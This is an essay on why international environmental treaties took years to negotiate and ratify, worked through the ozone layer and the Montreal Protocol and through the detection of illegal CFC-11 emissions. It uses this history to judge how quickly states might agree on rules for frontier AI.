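# Why international environmental agreements took decades, and what that implies for agreement on frontier AI

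## The stages of an environmental agreement and the possible causes of delay

An international environmental agreement is a treaty in which states accept common rules for a problem that crosses their borders, such as air pollution, overfishing or the loss of the ozone layer. Laurens, a treaty researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, cites an estimate of around 3,600 such agreements, and every member of the United Nations has signed at least one. Some took a few years to get from the first warning to binding limits, while others took several decades. The usual explanations for the slow ones are unsettled science, countries waiting for each other to act, and the difficulty of catching countries that cheat. These problems would cause delay at different stages of an agreement.

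There are now similar proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of any development above a set amount of computing power. The speed of agreement matters because the models keep changing during negotiations, and a treaty that came after a dangerous capability would prevent little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to the models' growing ability to complete long tasks.

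### Five stages

To say that an agreement "took thirty years" hides how states spent the years. It helps to cut the period into five.

1. First credible warning to formal talks. Scientists publish evidence of harm, and at some point governments agree to negotiate. Dating the start takes some judgement, since somebody has usually raised the alarm earlier and more vaguely.
2. Talks to adopted text. Adoption is the moment when negotiators agree the final text. The default at a treaty conference is a vote of two thirds of the states present, but states may choose another rule, and in environmental talks they often choose consensus.
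3. Adoption to entry into force. A signature normally shows only that a government supports the text. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it often needs a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, and so becomes binding, usually after a set number of ratifications. Some treaties add that certain kinds of state must be among the ratifiers.
4. Entry into force to compliance. Governments pass laws, firms and fleets change what they do, and behaviour comes within the agreed limits.
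5. Compliance to physical effect. The atmosphere or the fish stock responds, sometimes long afterwards. Diplomats cannot hurry this part. They can only finish early enough to leave room for it, which matters most where there is a danger threshold, a level of pollution or fishing beyond which the harm becomes abrupt or irreversible.

Many environmental agreements go through the middle stages more than once. States first adopt a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions but leaves binding limits to later agreements. They then negotiate protocols, which are treaties under the convention that add specific obligations and must each be ratified separately. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) attributes this approach to scientists' uncertainty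 about the problem and its remedies, and to governments' uncertainty about how to divide the work fairly.

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes protocols of this kind as a simpler and faster way to make treaties. That is plausible for each individual text. It is less obvious that this approach produces binding limits sooner, because a framework convention lets governments announce an agreement before they have done the hard bargaining. Delay is therefore better measured to the date of the first binding limits than to the date of the convention.

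### How long the talks last

As late as 2006, Gilligan and Simonelli wrote in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* that systematic empirical work on how long negotiations take was seriously lacking. They introduced a dataset of 170 agreements, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) used 168 agreements to test whether outside organisations, the number of parties and the agreement's intended duration affect the length of talks.

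When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer and talks on all other subjects were shorter. Most environmental treaties are in the second group, so their talks should be shorter when a UN body makes the first proposal. The proposal itself may not shorten the talks, because international organisations may tend to make proposals on subjects where states are already close to agreement.

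Permanence also slows bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds, in a random sample of agreements across several fields, that talks took twice as long for agreements without an end date as for those with one or with a short expected life. The proposed explanation is that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Negotiators can therefore reach agreement faster by including an expiry date, but they will have to negotiate again later. Most large environmental treaties have no expiry date.

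The clearest evidence on how the number of parties affects delay comes from trade. Rose and Moser's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* analysed 88 regional trade agreements concluded between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks took longer when more countries took part and when those countries came from different regions. The average was 28 months, according to their VoxEU column of the same title. Talks on a global pollutant involve nearly every country from every region, so 28 months is probably an underestimate for them.

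All these datasets include only negotiations that ended in agreement. Rose and Moser begin with the Doha round of world trade talks, which had by then gone on for more than a decade with no end in sight, but an unfinished negotiation has no total length to enter in the data. The averages therefore measure how long successful talks lasted, and anyone who reads them as the expected wait for a new treaty will be too optimistic. This has some practical importance because forecasters do reason from past cases. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* uses them to estimate that reaching a signed AI agreement would take about four years.

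### How long ratification takes

The figures for the time between adoption and entry into force are more specific to environmental agreements. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992), a study for the research institute IIASA, covered 61 multilateral environmental treaties from 1972 to 1992 and 31 European parties (30 states and the European Community). For each party, Korula averaged the years from a treaty's adoption to its entry into force for that party, across the treaties the party had accepted. The overall average was 4.2 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to 6.5.

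The communist governments were not clearly quicker to ratify than the democracies, though Korula had expected them to be because they had no real parliament to persuade. Eastern Europe averaged 4.1 years and the European Community's members 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korula guesses that rival interests inside the communist bureaucracies caused delays, as parliaments did elsewhere. The Nordic countries were faster, averaging 3.5 years against 4.3 for the rest of Europe. Richer countries also tended to ratify faster, as did countries whose citizens worried about climate change, while those whose citizens worried about local drinking water tended to ratify more slowly. The opinion data covered only 14 countries and the Community as a whole, too few to support firm conclusions.

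A treaty's subject made a larger difference. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, and treaties on river and sea pollution took 5.2. Korula suggests that press coverage, campaigning and scientific input pushed the atmospheric treaties through. But the difference may instead come from the sample. Korula counted only treaties already in force by June 1992, so a treaty adopted in 1988 was included only if it took four years or less. The recent treaties in the sample were therefore necessarily quick, and several of the atmospheric ones, including the two ozone treaties, were recent. The same rule excluded the Law of the Sea Convention, which was adopted in 1982 but still not in force. Korula also reports an earlier study by Spector, which found 5.8 years for 33 agreements spread over seven decades and likewise left out treaties that had not entered into force.

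Environmental treaties do not seem unusually slow at this stage. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, compiled by the intellectual property campaign group KEI, lists 29 treaties on copyright, patents and similar subjects that took an average of 4.1 years to enter into force. This average is only roughly comparable with Korula's figure, which is for individual parties rather than whole treaties.

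Ratification delays also vary widely around the average. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) covers 51 treaties and 4,467 ratifications worldwide up to October 2023. Among the states that ratified, the median delay after adoption was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate and 4,812 days, over thirteen years, for the 1997 convention on the uses of international rivers. Most states had ratified fewer than half of the 51 treaties, and the medians leave out states that never ratified, so they understate how slow the process is.

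Governments can act on a treaty before it enters into force. They can apply it provisionally, as they did for more than forty years with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The signatories of the 1979 Geneva convention on long-range air pollution set up its working groups and held annual meetings before it entered into force in 1983. A long gap before entry into force is therefore weak evidence that governments were inactive.

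### Three suspected causes

Scientific uncertainty is doubt about whether a harm is real, how large it is, what causes it or what would stop it. If it is the main cause of delay, most of the delay should fall between the first warning and the start of talks, and early texts should be vague and become more precise as evidence comes in. A government that dislikes the cost of acting can also use uncertainty as an excuse and ask for more research, so the most informative cases are those in which the delay continued after the science was settled.

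Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. Suppose two countries share an atmosphere. Cutting pollution costs a country 6 and gives each of the two countries a benefit of 4. If both cut, each receives 8 in benefits, or 2 after subtracting its own cost.

| | Country B cuts | Country B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A cuts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
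| **Country A does not cut** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 4 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −2 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A does better by not cutting in either case, and B reasons the same way. So neither cuts and both get 0, although neither doubts the science and both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cut.

This result depends on the numbers. If each cut brought a benefit of 7 to both countries instead of 4, a country would gain by cutting even alone, and there would be no free riding to overcome. Penalties also change the result. Suppose that a country which cuts restricts trade with one that does not, and the country outside loses 3. A country that stays out while the other cuts now gets 1, less than the 2 it would get by joining, so once both have cut, neither wants to stop. But if neither has started, the first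 to cut still drops from 0 to −2. The Toda Peace Institute's *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* describes the climate talks in similar terms, saying that every large emitter hesitates until the others act and that "no actor can safely move first". The arithmetic changes again when there are many countries instead of two, and economists have built treaty models to study that case.

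Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, using methods that range from self-reported statistics to on-site inspections. If A and B have both promised to cut but A cannot observe what B does, B can secretly break its promise, which gives B 4 and A −2. The trade penalty is then useless because nobody knows when to apply it. If verification is the obstacle, negotiations should stall over inspection and reporting, or cheating should surface after the agreement enters into force. Where negotiators adopted strict limits with little verification and most states complied anyway, something else must have caused the delay.

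### Rival explanations

To other negotiating countries, industry resistance can look just like free riding. A government will ask for more time whether it is stalling because foreign competitors have not acted or because a manufacturer at home objects. Observers can distinguish the two causes by watching what the government does when the industry changes its position and the other countries do not. Spector found that ratification took longer when a treaty linked business issues to environmental ones, and gave domestic business coalitions as a probable reason. Resistance can also come from within government. Korula recounts that the US Navy opposed restrictions on whaling because it wanted whale oil as a lubricant.

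Disputes over who pays arise even among states that all want an agreement. If B's cost of cutting in the example rises from 6 to 9 and both states cut, A still gets 2 but B gets −1, so B will refuse. A side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit given to a state so that it joins or complies, can make the deal acceptable to B. If A hands over 1.5, both finish with 0.5. The joint gain is only 1, though, and the two can argue for years over how to split it.

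Domestic ratification involves people who were not at the talks. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and Korula reports a calculation that 34 senators representing 7.1 per cent of the population could block one. Japan took six years to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the Lockheed scandal halted parliament's substantive work. A state that ratifies late is not necessarily a free rider. A UN study of 81 treaties in 1971 found that late ratification often came from short staffing, translation or the need for new laws, rather than from disagreement with the treaty's aims.

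Finally, consensus rules let a few unwilling governments hold up all the rest. Monheim and Walker, in *Paving the Way for Consensus*, call deciding by consensus among the 164 governments of the World Trade Organization extraordinarily difficult, and Laurens makes a similar complaint about updating environmental treaties. Skilled chairing may make consensus easier to reach. The UN climate summit in Copenhagen broke down in 2009, but the same process produced an agreement in Cancún a year later. *The ‘power of process’* argues that power and interests had barely changed in between, and credits much of the difference to how the hosts and the UN ran the talks. Two summits are a small sample, and the public failure in Copenhagen may itself have changed what delegates were willing to accept. But the formal rule was the same in both years, so consensus alone cannot explain why Copenhagen failed.

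## Ozone: from a 1974 hypothesis to a binding phase-out

The ozone treaties are the standard example of fast environmental diplomacy. The Montreal Protocol set the first binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, and governments agreed to it nine and a half months after they began negotiating those limits. But the first credible warning had come thirteen years before the Protocol, and more than half of that time passed before any treaty talks began.

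| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to the start of treaty talks | June 1974 to January 1982 | 7½ years |
| Talks on the Vienna Convention | January 1982 to March 1985 | 3 years 2 months |
| Vienna Convention to the start of protocol talks | March 1985 to December 1986 | 1 year 8 months |
| Talks on the Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | 9½ months |
| Montreal Protocol, adoption to entry into force | September 1987 to January 1989 | 15½ months |
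| Montreal Protocol to the London Amendment | September 1987 to June 1990 | 2 years 9 months |
| London Amendment, adoption to entry into force | June 1990 to August 1992 | 2 years 1 month |
| Kigali Amendment, first proposal to adoption | 2009 to October 2016 | 7 years |
| Kigali Amendment, adoption to entry into force | October 2016 to January 2019 | 2 years 2 months |

### The hypothesis and the aerosol bans

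In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that chemists had invented in 1928 to replace more hazardous substances in home refrigerators. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), by the middle of the century they were also in air conditioners, plastics and hairspray. CFCs are safe to handle because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, and Molina and Rowland concluded that they must rise into the stratosphere.

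The gases drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and free their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss matters because ozone filters out the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica, for a reason nobody knew in 1974. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, and the particles in these clouds help the chlorine destroy ozone.

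In 1974 the case against CFCs rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had observed any loss of ozone. Even so, US regulators banned CFC propellants in all but essential aerosols in March 1978, three years and nine months after the paper. Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced similar bans. Aerosols accounted for about half of American CFC use, and giving them up was cheap because other propellants and pump sprays already existed and many shoppers had stopped buying CFC sprays. The bans did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents, where CFCs had no ready replacement. World CFC production dipped for some years, then began to grow again in the early 1980s.

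The United States made and used about a third of the world's CFCs, as the Stimson Center notes, and it adopted its aerosol ban without any promise from the other producers. A government intent on free riding would have waited for them, so the ban suggests that free riding was a weaker force here than the standard theory of shared pollutants predicts, at least for the cheapest cuts.

### A convention without limits

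International work began in 1977, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a meeting that agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. In 1980 Norway hosted a group of like-minded governments and the European Commission, who decided to press for a convention. A working group of legal and technical experts started drafting in January 1982. According to the Stimson Center, its members could not agree on substance, so they proposed a framework treaty instead.

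Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation in the later talks, describes the dispute over how to control CFCs in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group, wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols. The European Community wanted a cap on the capacity to produce CFCs. Most of the Toronto Group had already banned aerosols, and the Community had already capped its capacity, well above what its factories were making. Each side was asking the other to adopt the kind of control it already had. Under an aerosol ban, European producers would have lost a large market and American ones almost nothing, while the cap would have left European firms plenty of room to grow.

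The science did not help break the stalemate. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the most likely eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent. Its estimate rose to more than 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The problem therefore seemed to be shrinking as the talks got under way, and a government that wanted to wait could point to the latest estimate. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the stalemate. But both blocs were reading the same reports, and each took the position that suited its own manufacturers. That looks more like industry resistance than honest disagreement about chemistry, with the falling estimates making the resistance easier to sustain.

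Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It committed them to share research and cooperate on future measures, but it did not limit any chemicals. They also approved a resolution, proposed by the Toronto Group, that called for talks on a follow-on protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible. The resolution did more to speed progress than the convention, which did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had agreed on the protocol.

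### Whether the ozone hole produced the treaty

On 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. They published eight weeks after the Vienna conference, so their discovery cannot explain the convention or the resolution that set a 1987 target for a protocol. The popular account nonetheless says that the discovery of the ozone hole shocked the world into signing a treaty. The Stimson Center repeats this account in its opening lines, which describe ozone loss as a problem discovered in 1985.

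The Antarctic ozone hole could explain why the protocol talks succeeded, but much of the science was unsettled when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Some scientists thought that chlorine had caused the hole, others that a change in air currents had carried ozone-poor air upwards, and others that the solar cycle was responsible. The computer models used to forecast global ozone loss had not predicted the hole. Scientists had not firmly established that ozone was falling outside Antarctica, nor had they measured a rise in ultraviolet light at the ground that they could trace to CFCs.

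Benedick says that the negotiators relied on models that forecast a slow worldwide loss of ozone if CFC production kept growing, and not on the Antarctic ozone hole, because its cause was unproven. A delegation that built its case on the hole would have been in trouble if the weather had turned out to be the cause. An American research aircraft was flying through the hole during the final session, and the results, which tied the loss to chlorine, came out two weeks after the signing.

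Benedick took part in the talks, but as a chief negotiator he may be inclined to credit negotiation. His account also covers only what delegates said to each other. The Antarctic ozone hole could still have influenced ministers and voters at home, and the Stimson Center reports one observer's view that the name "the ozone hole" was simple and dramatic enough to catch the public's attention.

But other things had also changed by December 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement required the agency to decide by November 1987. CFC sales were rising again, and in September 1986 the main American industry lobby had endorsed an international limit on growth. In the treaty, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Chlorine would have kept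 accumulating in the stratosphere after a cut of that size, so the cut makes little sense as a response to a hole that chlorine was thought to have caused. The hole probably made it harder for reluctant governments to walk away in 1987, but it had a much clearer effect on the London meeting in 1990, by which time scientists had explained it.

Governments signed binding limits while the science was still unsettled, although the degree of certainty seems to have affected how strict those limits were.

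### What the United States and DuPont stood to gain

When the talks opened in Geneva in December 1986, the United States asked for a freeze followed by cuts of about 95 per cent. The European Community would consider a freeze and perhaps a small reduction, and Japan and the Soviet Union were also reluctant. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, met the difficult delegations behind closed doors, put forward compromise figures as his own, and announced a signing for the autumn of 1987. It also helped that the Community's presidency happened to pass during the talks from Britain, whose chemical company ICI was a large producer, to Belgium and then to Denmark, which had sided with the Toronto Group.

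The American position nearly collapsed at home in the spring of 1987, when several departments tried to weaken it. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, became notorious for reportedly suggesting hats and sunglasses as an alternative to regulation. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits of controls far exceeded their costs, and President Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. The EPA published fuller estimates in 1988, which the economist Scott Barrett reproduces in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). They cover only the United States, up to 2165, and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

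| | All parties carry out the Protocol | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit was skin-cancer deaths avoided, many of them among people not yet born, so the totals depend heavily on how one values a life in the distant future. But the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, and the ratio would have had to be too high by that factor to change the conclusion. The United States therefore had a reason to cut whatever anyone else did, as in the case in the previous section's two-country example where each cut brings a country 7 and costs it 6. It still wanted a treaty, because the EPA estimated that American cuts alone would only postpone the damage. The world would lose half its ozone by 2100 without any controls, and 49 per cent with American controls alone.

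American companies had their own reason to want a treaty, because if the EPA was going to regulate them anyway, a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont, the most important of these companies, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it had promised to stop if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. It also began looking for substitutes, but cut the work back around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it came out in favour of international limits. Some European officials suspected that DuPont already had the new chemicals and that the American campaign was a commercial manoeuvre.

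On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The timing suggests that the science influenced this decision, but the commercial case had been building for longer. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell patented replacements at several times the price. Regulation prompted research into substitutes, and the prospect of substitutes then made the company readier to accept more regulation, so neither was the sole cause.

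### How the Protocol works

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent in the mid-1990s and by half at the end of the decade. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987. The Protocol could not enter into force until it had eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so most of the big users had to join.

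The Protocol requires governments to limit both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. This definition settled a dispute. A limit on production alone would have suited the European Community, the largest exporter, because its customers could not have built their own factories if it had cut its sales to them. A limit on consumption alone would have let exporters keep producing for other countries. Parties also count the chemicals in weighted groups, so a government can make its cuts wherever they are cheapest within a group. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one, and a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8.

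Checking compliance mostly means doing arithmetic on data that each government reports every year. A committee of ten parties reviews cases of non-compliance, names the countries concerned and helps them get back on schedule. Governments often report their own failures because this can bring them extra time and assistance. They adopted the protocol in 1987 without first setting up an inspectorate. The reporting system later failed to reveal illegal production of CFC-11 in China, which atmospheric scientists detected in 2018.

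Trade measures gave outsiders a reason to join. From 1990 parties could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the Protocol. Over the next few years they also banned exports of the chemicals to outsiders and imports from them of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Exporting to outsiders also carried a penalty from 1993, when a party could no longer subtract those sales in calculating its own consumption. The Protocol provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, which the parties dropped as impractical in 1993. The Stimson Center calls the trade restrictions a significant incentive both to join and to comply, and cites a count of only 15 manufacturers. With so few sellers, a country that stayed out would soon have had trouble buying CFCs.

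The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year ten more years to comply. This was not enough for China and India, which stayed out in 1987. Either could have undone the treaty by putting a CFC refrigerator in every home. India was worried about depending on foreign companies for the new technology. At London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching, meaning what a factory spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven donors and seven recipients run the Fund, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither side can outvote the other. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

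Donors have since become less generous. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, but only $360 million of that is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. That summer, the trade site Refindustry had reported that the Protocol's expert panel put the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion.

The adjustment procedure probably saved the most time. Once a chemical is on the Protocol's list, the parties can bring its deadline forward at one of their meetings, and the new date binds every party six months after formal notice, without fresh ratification. Later rounds of bargaining over the same chemical therefore skip most of the third stage, between adoption and entry into force. A two-thirds vote is enough if consensus fails, though the parties have never needed one. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the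 costs at least every four years, which gives the parties a regular occasion to tighten the limits. Only the addition of a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify.

### London, Kigali and the speed of later rounds

The parties used both routes in London in June 1990, sixteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. They adjusted the CFC schedule from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and amended the Protocol to add further chemicals and the Fund. In 1992 they adjusted the schedule again, moving the end of CFCs in industrialised countries forward to the start of 1996. Without the adjustment rule, governments would have had to ask their parliaments to ratify each new deadline while chlorine accumulated.

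The Kigali Amendment took much longer. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the amendment in 2009. Officials of the UN climate convention objected that these gases were their responsibility, and developing countries with fast-growing markets for air conditioning argued about dates and money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) dates the agreement to 15 October 2016, after an all-night session. The amendment requires parties to reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047 and separate timetables for two groups of developing countries. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

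In 2007 the same parties had agreed to speed up the end of HCFCs, an earlier generation of substitutes, after a campaign of about six months. HCFCs were already controlled under the Protocol, so an adjustment was enough. The comparison is imperfect because the HFC cuts affected more equipment and more money. But by 2009 the Protocol had universal membership, a working fund and twenty years of trust behind it, and adding one new family of gases still took seven years. Established institutions evidently shorten bargaining over matters the parties have already accepted in principle, but help much less with a new subject.

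### Was ozone an easy case?

Many people doubt that we can learn much from the ozone story about harder problems. When Tom Dlal celebrated the Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a commenter replied that ozone depletion was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, few plants and simple substitutes. According to American cost-benefit figures, the United States, the largest producer, would also have gained by acting alone. Climate negotiators have had none of these advantages.

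In a 1997 article, *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler compared how much countries cut their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989. The Protocol required almost nothing in those years, as its freeze began only in mid-1989, yet many countries had already made large reductions. Richer countries cut more, as one would expect if each government were providing as much ozone protection as it wanted for itself. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty largely formalized what its members were already prepared to do.

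Ulrich Wagner re-examined the statistics in 2009 and questioned Murdoch and Sandler's result. Governments were also negotiating the limits, signing them and bringing them into force between 1986 and 1989, so any company could see that limits were coming. Emissions figures cannot distinguish a firm that cut voluntarily from one that switched early because it expected a ban. Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about those years, their finding covers only the first and cheapest cuts. It does not explain why industrialised countries went from a 50% cut to a full phase-out by 1996, or why China and India joined only after the Fund existed. Barrett argues that the trade measures were essential to these later steps because they kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

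Another reply is that the treaty itself helped make the ozone problem easy. In 1987 nobody had a proven substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, and electronics companies said they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113. Within months of the signing, the telephone company AT&T was promoting a solvent made partly from orange peel. The negotiators did not have most of the substitutes that were plentiful by the 1990s.

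Methyl bromide shows the limits of this reply. The parties added this pesticide to the list in 1992, under the same rules and with the same fund as CFCs. American farmers, including strawberry growers, lobbied hard to keep it. They obtained exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and the phase-out slipped by years although alternatives existed. No company stood to profit from the replacement as DuPont did with CFCs. This difference supports the sceptics' view that the structure of the industry accounted for a good part of the speed of the CFC phase-out.

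Another participant in the forum exchange replied that AI is also concentrated, with only a handful of companies at the frontier. The comparison is fair on the number of companies, but DuPont could give up 2 per cent of its revenue and sell its customers something else. A company whose whole business is frontier AI has no other product to sell.

If the sceptics are right that ozone was an easy case, quick agreement on other problems seems unlikely, since even ozone took thirteen years to go from warning to first limits.

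### The state of the ozone layer

The last stage, from compliance to physical effect, is still under way. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but the molecules already in the air take decades to break down. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the UN's World Meteorological Organization reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

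The parties' scientific panel has issued the executive summary of its newest review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026. In its previous review, in 2022, the panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. The Antarctic recovery would then come about 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

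It is hard to judge the trend from a single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

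An exemption in the Protocol itself is a more serious threat to the schedule. Manufacturers may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, or ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock emissions are now delaying recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that feedstocks and spacecraft debris together could postpone full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

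## Cheating and its detection: CFC-11 emissions and Soviet whaling

The Montreal Protocol and the 1946 whaling convention both relied on governments' own reports, and large-scale cheating occurred under both. In 2018 scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production that had gone on for about five years, despite a worldwide ban from 2010. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. The Soviet Union secretly killed about 180,000 whales over about three decades, and this became known only after the state collapsed.

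### How air samples reveal emissions

Nobody can measure the world's emissions of a gas directly, but scientists can work them out from its concentration. The amount of CFC-11 in the air changes for only two reasons: emissions add to it, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it. So:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

CFC-11 lasts about 57 years on average, so roughly 1.7 per cent of it disappears each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions must have been replacing the other 0.9 per cent or so. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by 0.4 per cent a year, so emissions must have been replacing about 1.3 per cent. Some emissions are expected even under a ban, because old foam and cooling equipment leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks should shrink over time if nobody is adding to the stock.

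Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated emissions using air samples that NOAA collects about once a week at 12 remote sites. Their model treats the atmosphere as three connected boxes: the lower air of each hemisphere, and the stratosphere. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

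A shift in stratospheric winds could also have slowed the decline without any new emissions. Simulations by Montzka and colleagues, using the real winds of those years, showed that this could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, so the air there contains slightly more of it, and this gap between the hemispheres had widened by 50 per cent. No simulation with constant emissions reproduced that change. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn samples rich in CFC-11 were also rich in industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia, a pattern that had not existed before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source, since it would have had to start leaking about twice as fast, so the remaining explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

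### From eastern Asia to two Chinese provinces

Remote stations measure global emissions well but are poor at locating the country responsible, because the signal grows more diffuse with distance, as the atmospheric chemist Matt Rigby told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, therefore used two stations much nearer the suspected source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined the readings with weather data in models that simulate how pollution travels, a method the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from in and around Shandong and Hebei.

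That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because the monitoring networks have gaps, as the researchers wrote in *The Conversation* (2019). The measurements also could not identify the industry responsible, but *The New York Times* and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11.

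Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes, 10,000 below their 2014–2017 average. The region accounted for about 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the global fall.

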